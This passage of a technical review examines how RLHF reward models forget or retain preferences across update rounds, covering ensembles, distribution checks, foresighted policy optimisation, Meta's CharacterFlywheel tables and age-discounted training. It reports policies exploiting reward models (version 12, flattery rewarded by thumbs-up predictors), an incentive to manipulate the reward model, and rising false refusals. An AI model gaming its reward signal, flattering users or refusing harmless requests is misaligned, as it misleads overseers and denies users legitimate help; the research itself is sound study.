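The study is also limited as evidence about forgetting because every proxy started again from the same base model. The experiment therefore measures the effect of losing data, not the drift that comes from continuing to train the same parameters. With only the latest data, a proxy that continued from its predecessor might have done better, because it would keep some of what it had learned before, or worse, because it would inherit old errors. Four rounds took about 35 hours on one GPU for each seed, plus 18 hours of scoring by the gold model, so adding this condition would be practical.

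Wolf and colleagues also did not test the later proxies on comparisons from earlier rounds. A full retention matrix would need only sixteen accuracies, one for each of the four proxies on each of the four batches, and the gold model could label as many held-out pairs as needed. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that accuracy on earlier batches held steady in a deployed system whose reward models were trained on all the data so far.

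### Merging old and new reward models

A developer who has deleted the old comparisons may still have the old reward models. Wolf and colleagues tried three ways of combining them: taking the mean of their scores, taking the lowest score (worst-case optimisation), and averaging their parameters into a single model.

The wifi example shows how the first two differ. Version 1 is the original reward model, and version 2 is the model after the update that reversed the judgment.

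| Reward model | Refusal | Instructions | Margin | Margin if version 1 scores everything 5 higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Version 2 | 2.4 | 2.9 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mean | 2.7 | 1.95 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Lowest score | 2.4 | 1 | 1.4 | −0.5 |

Both combinations restore the preference for the refusal, and taking the lowest score restores more of it. But as the last column shows, adding 5 to all of version 1's scores leaves its own margin unchanged while making version 2 always supply the minimum, so the old judgment has no effect. Worst-case optimisation therefore only makes sense if the developer first puts the models on a common scale. Adding a constant to one version's scores doesn't change the mean margin, but averaging dilutes the old judgment. If the first of four versions scores a refusal 5 points higher than the instructions and the other three score the instructions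 2 points higher, the mean margin is −0.25, which favours the instructions.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) found that, within a single round, ensembles almost always beat one reward model. When ensembles picked the best-scoring response from a policy's many candidates, they improved final performance by up to about 30%, and by up to about 75% when a quarter of the labels were wrong. Using the ensemble's lowest score prevented overoptimisation in both cases, but using the mean did not prevent it with the noisy labels.

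Averaging the reward models' parameters takes less compute than running an ensemble, because the policy trains against a single model. In round four, an ensemble has to run four. *WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) proposed averaging for reward models fine-tuned from the same pretrained network. The shared starting point matters because the average of two networks lies halfway along the straight line between their parameters, and a network at that point is not guaranteed to work. Su and colleagues had this problem when they averaged their image reward model with its original model, as visual understanding degraded along the line between the two.

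In the four-round simulation with 70-million-parameter proxies, neither the mean nor the parameter average clearly improved on the latest proxy alone, and neither matched training on all the data. One reason may be that each proxy had learned from a different policy's responses, whereas the earlier studies combined models trained on similar data. With 160-million-parameter proxies, the mean and the lowest score both gained substantially and came close to the all-data result by the fourth round. This is encouraging for teams without their old comparisons, but the evidence comes from only two proxy sizes, both tiny by current standards.

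### What average scores missed

The usual check for overoptimisation compares the proxy's average score with the gold model's. These averages can be close even when the proxy badly overrates a few responses, and those are the responses a policy learns to produce. Wolf and colleagues therefore also compared the full score distributions, using the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) defines MMD as the largest difference between a function's average on one sample and its average on the other, across a certain class of smooth functions.

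In practice one computes it from similarities between scores. Wolf and colleagues first rescaled each model's scores to mean zero and variance one, so that a mere change of units would not count. They then used a similarity that is 1 for equal scores and falls towards 0 as they move apart, such as $k(a,b)=e^{-(a-b)^2/2}$. With $a,a'$ drawn from the gold scores and $b,b'$ from the proxy's,

$$\text{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}\,k(a,a') + \mathbb{E}\,k(b,b') - 2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(a,b).$$

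Suppose the gold model scores half of the responses −1 and half +1, while the proxy scores three quarters of them −0.58 and the rest 1.73. Both sets of scores have mean zero and variance one. The average similarity is 0.57 between pairs of gold scores, 0.65 between pairs of proxy scores and 0.55 between a gold score and a proxy score, so the squared discrepancy is 0.57 + 0.65 − 2 × 0.55 = 0.12. It is above zero because the proxy gives a quarter of the responses unusually high scores and the gold model does not.

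The average scores of the proxy and gold models moved closer together with every round. Within each round, the discrepancy also fell at first, as the policy's responses came to resemble those in the proxy's training data. It rose again once the policy had moved far enough, and it rose fastest in the first round. The proxies still had errors at the extremes that did not show in the averages.

A low discrepancy does not prove that a reward model is good, however, so the measure cannot replace a test on old pairs. In the final round, discrepancy was consistently low for proxies trained on only the latest data, even though training on all the data gave better gold scores. Like the spread of scores in *HPSv3++*, it also does not depend on which response received which score, so it can be zero even when the rankings are completely reversed.

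### Policies that do not recover

Wolf and colleagues also varied where the policy started each round. Restarting it from its original parameters was the most robust choice. When it continued from the previous round, it overoptimised again in the second round, and its mean gold score stayed at or below zero in the third and fourth. Its outputs had lost much of their variety. Starting from a point between the old and new parameters gave steady improvement but still did worse than restarting from the original ones.

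A loss of variety in the policy's outputs also harms the next reward model, because annotators can only compare what the policy writes. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) warned that a reward model's errors can accumulate and become hard to correct once the policy stops producing diverse alternatives.

### How a policy changes its own reward model

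Gauthier and colleagues worked out this feedback mathematically. Write $\theta$ for the policy's parameters, $\phi$ for the reward model's, and $J(\theta,\phi)$ for what the policy maximises, its average reward minus the penalty for straying from the reference model. Retraining the reward model on the policy's responses gives new parameters $\phi^*(\theta)$, which depend on the policy. The full gradient of the policy's objective therefore has two parts:

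$$\frac{d}{d\theta}J(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)) = \frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta} + \frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}\,\frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta}, \qquad \frac{d\phi^*}{d\theta} = -H^{-1}\,\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\phi\,\partial\theta}.$$

The first part is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the reward model as fixed. The second, called parameter steering, describes how a change in the policy's responses would change the retrained reward model. $L$ is the reward model's loss and $H$ is the curvature of that loss, the same kind of matrix that EWC approximates. The formula uses the inverse of $H$, so new responses move the reward model most in directions where the loss is flat and the data hardly constrain the model.

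Standard algorithms leave out the second part. By the time retraining has corrected one error, the policy has moved to another region where the scores are unreliable. Gauthier and colleagues call this outcome "alignment collapse".

Their remedy, foresighted policy optimisation (FPO), puts an approximation of the missing part back. Since inverting $H$ is impractical, they replace it with the identity matrix and consider only how training on a response would change that response's own score. For a reward model trained on numerical ratings with squared error, the correction is

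$$-\gamma\,(r-U)\,\lVert\nabla_\phi r\rVert^2,$$

where $r$ is the response's score, $U$ its true value and $\gamma$ a chosen strength. If a response scores 4 but deserves 1, the squared gradient is 2 and $\gamma$ is 0.1, the policy receives 4 − 0.6 = 3.4. A response that deserves 4 and scores 1 gets a bonus of the same size.

The exact steering term also favours responses that would raise the scores of other responses after retraining, whether or not those higher scores are deserved. This creates an incentive to manipulate the reward model. The simplified, practical version largely removes that incentive, so the simplification may have a benefit beyond saving computation.

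#### Telling this drift from forgetting

A team that keeps its old reward models can check whether an error comes from forgetting by running all of them on the affected response pairs. If no earlier version ordered the pairs correctly, nothing was forgotten, and a penalty on parameter changes would only preserve the error.

Yet keeping old data helps against both. In one experiment, Gauthier and colleagues replaced the language model with a policy that chooses points in a ten-dimensional space, where the true reward is a single sharp peak. The reward model was a small network that continued training from step to step on a buffer of the 50 most recent samples. Standard training approached the peak and then drifted away, while FPO reached it. Changing the buffer size to 1 or 500 did not reliably prevent the drift, but keeping the full history let standard training come close to the peak. A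 larger reward model, with 256 units per layer instead of 32, also largely eliminated the drift. This setup is closer than the four-round simulation to one where the reward model carries its parameters forward, and keeping all the data helped here too.

FPO's practical version can amplify the effect of forgetting on the policy. Real developers do not know $U$, so Gauthier and colleagues estimate the error from the reward model's last update. If retraining lowered a response's margin, their method treats the response as having been overrated and penalises it further. Suppose an unrelated batch of cooking comparisons lowered the wifi refusal's margin from 2 to −0.5. The method would treat this drop as a correction and push the policy further away from refusing. In their language model run, the estimate had the right sign about 93% of the time, but they trained only the final layer of the reward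 model, against a judge that never changed.

That run trained a one-billion-parameter Llama policy for 500 steps, with one prompt per step. A frozen model of the same size supplied the "true" preferences. Another AI model then compared the trained policies' answers to 817 questions designed to elicit common misconceptions. Excluding ties, FPO with access to the true preferences won 63.2% of comparisons against standard training, and the version that estimates them won 54.6% (242 wins to 201, with 374 ties).

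The larger gain is hard to interpret. The frozen model scored each response by how predictable its wording was, which is a poor measure of truth. Some of the improvement also seems to come from caution, since the policy sometimes avoided a mistake by declining to answer. In one case, it failed to name the United Arab Emirates from a plain description. The smaller gain is the relevant one for real use, but it comes from a single training run.

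### A reward predictor that kept its knowledge

Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, tested directly whether the component that predicts rewards forgets. The experiment used a small agent that solves grid-world puzzles, such as fetching a key or avoiding lava. The agent learns a model of its surroundings, including a "reward head" that predicts the reward at each moment, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of events. It learned four puzzles one after another and replayed stored experience from all of them.

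Before the test, Nijjer recorded a prediction that the reward head would forget some tasks. Nijjer measured forgetting by subtracting the average predicted reward at moments without reward from the average at moments of real success, then dividing the final difference by the difference just after the agent had learned the task. A ratio of 1 means no loss. For the task that the policy forgot in all three runs, the ratios were 0.99, 1.06 and 1.01, so the prediction was wrong. The policy's score on that task fell to 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, below the pass mark of 0.6.

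The reward head also separated success from failure almost as well on the degraded policy's new attempts (a difference of 0.87) as on the stored ones (0.90). This matters because a policy that has drifted produces behaviour unlike that in the archive.

The surviving knowledge was enough to repair the policy. Nijjer froze everything else and retrained the policy on imagined attempts alone. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed in all three runs, but imitating the best quarter of the imagined attempts, as graded by the frozen reward and value predictions, succeeded in all three. When Nijjer interleaved this "dream rehearsal" with normal training, the agent kept all four tasks in every run, which replay alone never achieved. It also kept all eight tasks in a longer sequence.

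How the agent used its reward predictions also mattered. On one lava task, the first grading rule kept adding value after an imagined attempt had ended, and the agent walked into the lava in 10% to 38% of the attempts the rule selected for imitation. An accurate reward model can still train a policy badly if the training procedure uses its predictions wrongly. The policy may also forget earlier preferences even if the reward model retains them. In the summarisation experiment by Zhang and colleagues, protecting the reward model prevented only about half of the policy's forgetting.

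The grid-world result applies only partly to preference models. The rewards came from the environment and never changed, so there were no disagreements between annotators and no new guidelines. The agent's world model had 17 million parameters, and the agent kept every experience. Like the other simulations, this result suggests that a reward model tends to retain what it learned from old data if it keeps training on all of that data. It gives a team that has deleted its old data no reason to expect the same retention.

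In one of Nijjer's side experiments, freezing the policy's weights after the first task did not preserve the skill when the rest of the agent kept learning without replay. The score fell to 0, 0 and 0.07 because the internal representations that the frozen weights relied on had changed. A developer who freezes a reward model's scoring layer but keeps training the language model beneath it could lose old judgments in the same way.

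## Fifteen versions of a deployed chat model

Anthropic and Meta have both described updating reward models over many rounds with human annotators. Both kept their old comparisons, so their experience is mainly evidence about full retraining. Only Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* includes a table of how accurately each new reward model ranked the pairs from earlier batches.

### Weekly rounds at Anthropic and Meta

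Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, updated Anthropic's reward models and policies roughly once a week for about five weeks. In each round they added the new comparisons to all the existing ones and trained new reward models instead of continuing to train the previous ones. The share of comparisons from red-teaming, in which annotators try to provoke harmful responses, fell from 49% of the first 86,000 to 27% of the final 162,000 because almost everything they collected later was about helpfulness.

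The mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons matters because the two goals conflict. A reward model trained mainly on one kind of comparison did much worse than chance on the other. Larger models lost less accuracy when the mixture was uneven. When Bai and colleagues gave the harmlessness comparisons ten times their normal weight, the error rate on helpfulness rose by 7.4% in a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% in one with 52 billion.

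The final reward model correctly ordered 74% of the test pairs from the first dataset, 70% from the second and 67% from the third. The researchers attribute the decline to the quality of the responses, since two good answers are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one. These figures are only the last row of a retention matrix. Without an earlier model's accuracy on the same pairs, they don't show whether accuracy on the first dataset was once higher than 74%.

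The regressions the researchers did report concern the policy. Early versions recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure, because training had optimized too much for harmlessness and too little for helpfulness. The researchers partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning. They suspected that this change also kept the final policy from improving in harmlessness comparisons.

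Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) describes 14 weekly batches, which grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356. Meta trained one reward model on all of its helpfulness comparisons and another on all of its safety comparisons. Helpfulness data made up only about 10% of the safety model's training mixture, which limits the damage that a large batch of cooking comparisons, for example, can do to safety judgments. Meta also held out 1,000 comparisons from every batch, enough for a retention matrix with 14 columns, but published accuracy only for the pooled test sets.

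The third version of the Llama 2 chat model was worse than its predecessors at writing rhyming poems, an example of forgetting in the policy. Meta had trained it only on the previous version's best responses, as scored by the reward model. Later versions were also trained on the best responses from all earlier versions, a form of replay. *Llama 2* reports that this fixed the problem but gives no figures.

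### How CharacterFlywheel updated its models

*CharacterFlywheel*, published in March 2026, covers the models behind AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta developed 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025. It tested the first seven before the public launch in July 2024 and deployed the other eight afterwards. After the launch, a typical cycle ran as follows:

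1. Meta collected conversations with the current policy from users and internal testers, and filtered out unsafe and private content.
2. Annotators compared pairs of responses and chose the more engaging one.
3. Meta trained reward models on all the comparisons collected so far.
4. It trained a new policy from Llama 3.1 70B, a general language model with 70 billion parameters. The reward models selected training examples and then guided reinforcement learning.
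5. For a week, it compared the new policy with the current one on randomly assigned users, usually with 10% of traffic in each group.

The last step measured engagement in two ways. Breadth is the average share of the test period in which users were active, and depth is the average amount of activity among those who were active at all.

The reward models were trained on all earlier comparisons, but the policy did better with recent prompts. In one user test, reinforcement learning on prompts from the latest model's conversations gave 10.6% more depth of engagement and 1.6% more breadth than training on prompts from earlier versions. The test did not measure whether the policy retained older skills, so it does not contradict the result for rhyming poems.

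### Four reward models on four batches

Meta evaluated four successive reward models, dated September to December 2024, on two kinds of comparison. For static comparisons, annotators read an existing conversation and ranked possible final responses. The table shows the share of these pairs that each model ordered correctly.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
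|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

For interactive comparisons, annotators chatted with a character themselves and ranked two responses at each turn.

| Reward model trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
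|---|---|---|---|---|
| September | 60.8% | 50.3% | 50.0% | 51.3% |
| October | 63.4% | 64.4% | 51.0% | 52.1% |
| November | 64.5% | 62.4% | 62.8% | 54.6% |
| December | 64.4% | 63.1% | 64.8% | 66.9% |

On the September static batch, accuracy fell by one point after the first update and then rose above its starting value. Backward transfer, the average change in accuracy on an old batch since the model first learned it, is +2.0 points for static comparisons and +1.4 for interactive ones. Only October's interactive batch ended below its starting value, falling from 64.4% to 62.4% and then rising to 63.1%. If each test set had 1,000 pairs, as in *Llama 2*, the standard error of a single accuracy would be about 1.5 points, so chance could explain a dip of this size.

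Accuracy was much lower on future batches, ranging from 50.0% to 54.6% on interactive comparisons that a reward model had not yet trained on. Guessing scores 50%, so the September model was almost useless for judging October's interactive conversations. *CharacterFlywheel* attributes this to the changing nature of live conversations. Such a steep drop within a month also suggests that the models relied partly on features specific to a batch. Some responses came from a pool of policies and others from prompts designed to rewrite them, so a reward model could have learned to recognise a source that usually won. If so, it would have had to learn again whenever the sources changed.

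The old model scored near 50% on the new batch, so its judgments neither helped nor hurt on average. If the new batch had contradicted the old one, the score would have been well below 50%, as happened with Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. Meta's batches may therefore have been easy to learn together. Conflicting batches would be harder for a reward model to learn without forgetting.

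The pooled results are less informative about retention. On all static comparisons up to December, accuracy rose from 65.2% for the September model to 74.6% for the December model. But much of that rise comes from learning new data, since the September model had never trained on the later batches.

### Why accuracy held

Two features of the process made forgetting less likely. Every reward model trained on all the comparisons to date, so the September pairs were still in the training data in December. Meta also changed its annotation guidelines only when the product required it. The team credits this stability with keeping the batches compatible, because annotators kept preferring the same kind of response and new labels did not contradict old ones.

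Both explanations are plausible, but the experiment cannot separate them. Meta neither trained a reward model on the newest batch alone nor continued training the September model on October's comparisons without the earlier ones. Either run would show how much the old data contributed. The table shows that a single 70-billion-parameter model can fit four months of comparisons at once, but not that a reward model would retain September's judgments after it stopped training on them, which is the situation EWC was designed for.

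After version 12 used too many emojis, Meta changed the guidelines slightly to moderate emoji use in later versions. Accuracy on November's static comparisons still rose from 72.5% to 75.4% in the December model, so any conflict between the old and new labels was too small or too rare to lower the average.

#### Losses hidden by noisy labels

A separate experiment in *CharacterFlywheel* suggests that some tests would fail to detect forgetting. Three annotators judged each pair in a set taken from user conversations, and Meta trained a reward model on the pairs where all three agreed. On held-out pairs with unanimous labels, training raised accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9%. When each test pair instead had one randomly chosen annotator's label, accuracy stayed at 59.0%.

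If a later update erased everything the model had learned from this training, the test with single labels would register no loss. The reason is simple arithmetic. Suppose a fraction $q$ of the test labels is wrong at random. A reward model with true accuracy $a$ then has a measured accuracy of

$$a(1-q) + (1-a)q = q + a(1-2q).$$

With $q = 0.2$, a true fall of 5 points is measured as a fall of 3. Such noise can shrink a measured difference but not remove it, so there must be other reasons why the 4-point gain disappeared completely. One is that pairs on which annotators disagree may have no stable answer to learn. A developer who builds a retention matrix should therefore get several labels for each test pair, even if single labels are good enough for training. Single labels were good enough in Meta's experiment, where models trained on them did about as well on the unanimous pairs.

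### The failure of version 12

Version 12, released in November 2024, had a win rate of 70.7% on user traffic, the highest of any version. Win rate, one of Meta's main measures, is how often a reward model scores the new policy's response above the previous policy's response to the same prompt. On internal traffic, version 12's win rate was only 43.7%. With real users, depth fell by 2.9% (95% confidence interval −5.6% to −0.2%), and breadth hardly changed.

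*CharacterFlywheel* diagnoses overfitting. Reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model for user traffic scored highly but that the reward model's training data covered poorly. The same overoptimisation seen in the simulated rounds also occurred with real users.

Forgetting is a less likely explanation, since the retention matrix shows little of it. The November reward model included data up to a week before version 12's release. It was more accurate than its October predecessor on both older static batches, but two points less accurate on October's interactive batch. The internal win rate also shows that Meta still had a reward signal against version 12 when it released that version. The failure came from optimising too hard against the other signal. Running the older reward models on version 12's responses would test the diagnosis directly, but Meta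 reports no such check.

Meta's remedy was to limit how far the policy could exploit the reward model. It decided to keep win rates below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning.

The figures for the eight deployed versions support the second rule better than the first. The gap is the user win rate minus the internal win rate.

| Version | Win rate, user traffic | Win rate, internal traffic | Gap | Change in breadth | Change in depth |
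|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 52.2% | 49.7% | 2.5 | −0.4% | +3.5% |
| 9 | 53.6% | 59.4% | −5.8 | +1.7% | +1.4% |
| 10 | 63.7% | 65.8% | −2.1 | +2.1% | +3.8% |
| 11 | 66.5% | 63.7% | 2.8 | +4.5% | +18.2% |
| 12 | 70.7% | 43.7% | 27.0 | +0.1% | −2.9% |
| 13 | 58.8% | 57.3% | 1.5 | +2.1% | +19.4% |
| 14 | 68.1% | 57.3% | 10.8 | +8.8% | +11.2% |
| 15 | 55.7% | 50.3% | 5.4 | +0.4% | +5.0% |

Versions 11 and 14 both exceeded 65% on user traffic and were among the most successful. Version 14 came after Meta had adopted the limit, and *CharacterFlywheel* states that versions 13 to 15 kept to it, although only a second type of reward model, which reads both responses together, put version 14 at 64.0%. The limit is a reasonable precaution, but it is based on one failure. The 27-point gap, by contrast, clearly separates version 12 from all the others.

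#### Comparing two reward models

Bai and colleagues tried an early form of this comparison in 2022. They split their preference data in half, trained a reward model on each half, and trained a policy against only one of the models. The two models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave higher scores than the other, a sign that the policy was exploiting errors specific to that model.

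Two reward models can also share an error, especially if their data come from the same source. Meta's user and internal conversations differ more than two random halves of one dataset would, which makes shared errors less likely. For Llama 2, Meta compared its own reward models with a more general one trained on public datasets. *Llama 2* reports no divergence and suggests that frequent updates may have prevented it.

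Meta also changed how it used signals from user behaviour after version 12. It had trained models to predict, for example, whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or give a thumbs-up. Users often gave a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when flattery and thanks are common, so the thumbs-up model learned to reward flattery. Users rarely gave one to a clarifying question, even a useful one. Meta now uses these predictions only as additional scores for selecting training examples, not as a direct reward in reinforcement learning.

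### Regressions in the policy

*CharacterFlywheel* describes the whole process as self-correcting, because monitoring exposes regressions and the next rounds of data repair them. For example, the rate of false refusals (harmless requests that the policy refused) on internal conversations rose from 17.0% in version 4 to 29.0% in version 5, and was back to 16.8% by version 10.

Coding did not recover in the same way. On MBPP, a benchmark of short programming problems, the policy scored 70.0% in version 8 and 55.8% in version 14, compared with 86.0% for the original Llama model. Meta restarted the policy from Llama each time, so each new round of training removed part of this skill again rather than adding to earlier losses. Meta cared mainly about social conversation and may have accepted the loss, but the example suggests that this kind of process repairs only the regressions its developers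 choose to correct.

### Safety judgments and the goal of engagement

The retention matrix has no separate column for safety. Meta filtered unsafe content out of the conversations before annotation, so the comparisons probably include few dangerous requests. Separate classifiers block unsafe prompts and responses, and Meta trains the policy on additional safety data. These measures protect users, but with them in place, a reward model could become worse at judging safety without any visible change in the product.

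Even if the batches contained such pairs, the averages could hide a serious loss. Suppose 2% of the September test pairs concern self-harm, and accuracy on them falls from 90% to 50%. Accuracy on the whole batch would fall by only 0.8 points, less than the dip in the September static column. Tests on individual pairs can detect such losses.

A reward model's scores can change with little effect on its average accuracy, even on a test set devoted to safety. *Llama 2* describes an experiment in which Meta added a term to the safety reward model's loss that taught it to separate safe responses from unsafe ones. The share of unsafe responses that the model caught at a fixed threshold rose from 73.0% to 90.4%, but its average accuracy on safety comparisons rose only from 63.7% to 64.5%. An update that undid this improvement would therefore lower average accuracy by just 0.8 points. Accuracy depends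 only on which response scores higher, and even without the extra term the model correctly ordered 93.0% of the pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one. The threshold test depends on the scores themselves, which matter because Meta also used a score threshold in reinforcement learning to decide when the safety score should replace the helpfulness score.

CharacterFlywheel's focus on engagement further limits the evidence. Its annotators chose the more engaging response, and its user tests measured activity. Suppose a user writes that it is late and they should go to bed. One response wishes them good night, and another begins a new story to keep them talking. If a reward model once scored the first response higher and an update reversed that ranking, users might well become more active, and the change would count as an improvement in the test. Stable accuracy on engagement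 comparisons is therefore weak evidence that a reward model would retain preferences that conflict with engagement.

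## When an earlier preference should be forgotten

Suppose a developer collects 1,000 comparisons about medical questions in each of ten rounds. For the first eight rounds, annotators follow guidelines that favour referring the user to a doctor. Before the ninth, the developer changes the guidelines to favour direct answers. The guidelines on dangerous requests stay the same, so the reward model should reverse its preference on medical questions but still prefer responses that refuse to explain how to get into a neighbour's wifi.

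Methods that protect old judgments make this update harder. If the developer retrains on all the data, only 2,000 of the 10,000 medical labels favour the direct answer, so the Bradley-Terry model fits a probability of 20% for that answer and a margin of log(0.2/0.8) = −1.39. An EWC penalty computed after round 8 also holds the model to the outdated judgment. Plain fine-tuning on the two newest medical batches would teach the new preference but could easily lower the margins of the refusals.

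A developer who knows what changed can delete or relabel the 8,000 outdated pairs and retrain. This is probably the best solution if the old comparisons still exist and have topic labels. A stored Fisher diagonal can't be edited this way because it averages the medical and safety pairs together. Automatic methods are more useful when nobody announced the change, for example because users' tastes changed on their own.

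### Discounting comparisons by age

One automatic method gives older comparisons less weight. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2024), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, applied it to DPO. If comparison $i$ dates from time step $t_i$ and the current step is $T$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i \gamma^{\,T-t_i-1}\log\sigma(m_i),$$

with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. They derive the same formula for an explicit reward model first. It discounts the comparisons themselves, whereas the decay factor in online EWC discounts accumulated Fisher information, so it requires keeping the old data and recording when each label was collected.

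The table applies the formula to the medical example. The last column gives the weight of a safety comparison from round 1 relative to one from round 10.

| $\gamma$ | Probability of preferring the direct answer | Margin | Weight of a round 1 safety comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no discount) | 20% | −1.39 | 100% |
| 0.9 | 29% | −0.89 | 39% |
| 0.7 | 52% | 0.10 | 4% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.10 | 0.2% |

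At $\gamma = 0.7$ the medical judgment has only just reversed, yet the oldest safety comparisons have lost 96% of their weight. The formula applies one $\gamma$ to all comparisons, which assumes that every preference becomes outdated at the same rate. A low weight is harmless if nothing else in training conflicts with the old pairs, because scaling their loss doesn't move its minimum. It becomes a problem when new comparisons change the same parameters, as the comparisons about direct medical answers might.

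Son and colleagues tested the method on the seven-billion-parameter Llama 2. They spread 10,000 comparisons over 100 time steps and switched the labels from one reward model's preferences to another's partway through. When the switch came late and affected most pairs, discounting improved accuracy by up to 20 points over ordinary DPO. When the two reward models disagreed on 70% of pairs or fewer, the methods did about equally well. Discounting also did no harm when preferences never changed.

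These tests measured agreement with the newest labels, so they did not separately measure whether the method kept judgments that should have been kept. In another experiment, the labels changed from favouring helpfulness to favouring safety, and the method succeeded by discarding the older helpfulness labels. If the order had been reversed, the same formula would have discarded the safety labels.

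Choosing $\gamma$ also requires some knowledge of the drift. In their theoretical analysis, Son and colleagues set it using a known upper bound on how far the true preferences move in total. In the helpfulness and safety experiment, they calculated it from the date of the switch, which a real developer may not know. But the exact value may not matter much, since accuracy in a small synthetic test stayed above 80% for any $\gamma$ from 0.5 to 0.97.

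*Detection Augmented Learning In Non-Stationary Bandit Environments* (2026) adds a change detector to an ordinary learning algorithm and restarts the algorithm when it detects a change, so the rate of change doesn't need to be known. The algorithm doesn't steadily forget while preferences are stable, but a restart discards valid judgments along with outdated ones.

### Restoring uncertainty where predictions fail

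*PEARL*, from November 2026, describes a bandit designed to forget only what has become wrong. A bandit is a learning system that chooses one option at a time and sees feedback only on that choice. Here the options are four responses to a user's prompt, written by different language models, and a network with about 100,000 parameters predicts how the user would rate each one.

The system also keeps a matrix $A$, which adds up the outer products $gg^{\top}$ of the network's internal features $g$ for every response it has shown. Like an accumulated Fisher matrix, $A$ grows in directions where the model has seen a lot of data. Each interaction then runs as follows:

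1. The network predicts a rating $\mu$ for each response, and the matrix supplies an uncertainty $\sigma = \sqrt{g^{\top}A^{-1}g}$.
2. The system shows the response with the highest $\mu + 4\,\varepsilon\,\sigma$, where $\varepsilon$ is a running average of its recent errors for this user. It therefore experiments more with users it predicts badly.
3. The user rates the response, and the system adds $gg^{\top}$ to $A$, which lowers the uncertainty in that direction.
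4. If the prediction error $e$ is larger than $\varepsilon$, the system adds $0.01\,e^2\,gg^{\top}$ to $A^{-1}$, which raises the uncertainty in the same direction again. A cap keeps it from exceeding its initial level.

Suppose a user has always liked short, formal answers, and the matrix holds the equivalent of 100 observations about length and 100 about formality. The user now wants long answers. The system predicts 0.9 for a short answer and gets 0.2, an error of 0.7. If $g$ points only along length, the inverse entry for length rises from 0.010 to 0.015, as if the system had seen only 68 observations about length. The entry for formality does not change, whereas a uniform discount would have raised both entries.

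In *PEARL*, the prediction error affects which responses the system tries next. It does not set the strength of a penalty on the network's weights, although the paper's full title includes the word "regularized". The weights change through ordinary training on the 2,000 most recent ratings, with no protection for older ones.

#### Results with simulated changes

The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated responses from 21 language models. After initial training, the researchers inverted every rating from a quarter, half or three quarters of the users, so that their favourite responses became their least favourite. The table shows the average rating of the chosen responses, on a scale from 0 to 1, after ten passes over the data. The greedy method trains on the same schedule but always picks the response with the highest predicted rating.

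| Method | No users changed | 25% changed | 50% changed | 75% changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PEARL | 0.681 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.667 |
| PEARL without step 4 | – | 0.649 | 0.616 | 0.640 |
| Fixed amount of exploration | – | 0.639 | 0.610 | 0.632 |
| Greedy | 0.684 | 0.631 | 0.601 | 0.621 |
| No further training | 0.664 | 0.604 | 0.541 | 0.480 |
| Random choice | 0.554 | 0.548 | 0.542 | 0.537 |

Selective forgetting, the fourth step, added 2.5 points (hundredths of the scale) when half the users changed, but only 0.2 when a quarter did. With half changed, uniform forgetting did worse than PEARL. Sliding windows scored at most 0.560, discounting the matrix at most 0.614, and restarts 0.621. Raising the uncertainty after every rating, not only after unusually large errors, scored 0.637. The direction of the forgetting therefore mattered more than the error threshold.

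PEARL's advantage took several passes to appear. After one pass, the greedy method led by 1.3 points when a quarter of users had changed their preferences, the two were statistically tied when half had, and PEARL led by 4.7 points when three quarters had. A deployed system processes each interaction only once, so the single-pass results may be a better guide to how the methods would perform in use. In another test, three quarters of the users changed gradually over three passes. The greedy method led during the change, but PEARL finished 3.6 points ahead. The version without step 4 finished only 0.2 points behind PEARL, so nearly all of that gain came from exploration.

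The simulation also differs from the problem that motivated the method, because inverting all of a user's ratings reverses the preference for formality as well as the one for length. The change is partial only in that some users change and others do not. *PEARL* reports that errors after the inversion were larger for users who said they cared strongly about qualities such as helpfulness and factuality. This does not show that real preferences change one quality at a time, because the inversion reversed all of a user's preferences at once.

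A similar idea could make a Fisher penalty selective. In the two-parameter reward model, old medical pairs that reward declining would penalize changes to $\theta_1$. If the developer had stored those pairs' contribution to the full Fisher matrix separately, subtracting it would leave only the safety pairs' penalty on changes to $\theta_1 + \theta_2$. The model could then lower $\theta_1$ and raise $\theta_2$ by the same amount without changing the safety margin. *PEARL* does not test this, and a diagonal penalty would still resist the change in $\theta_1$.

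*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) avoids retraining. Its model infers the current reward from example comparisons supplied as input, along with how long people took to choose. Replacing the examples changes the inferred preferences but not the parameters, so there is no forgetting in the usual sense, but someone still has to decide which examples are current.

### What a disagreement can mean

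All these methods respond to disagreement between old and new labels, but the labels do not show why they disagree, and different causes require opposite responses.

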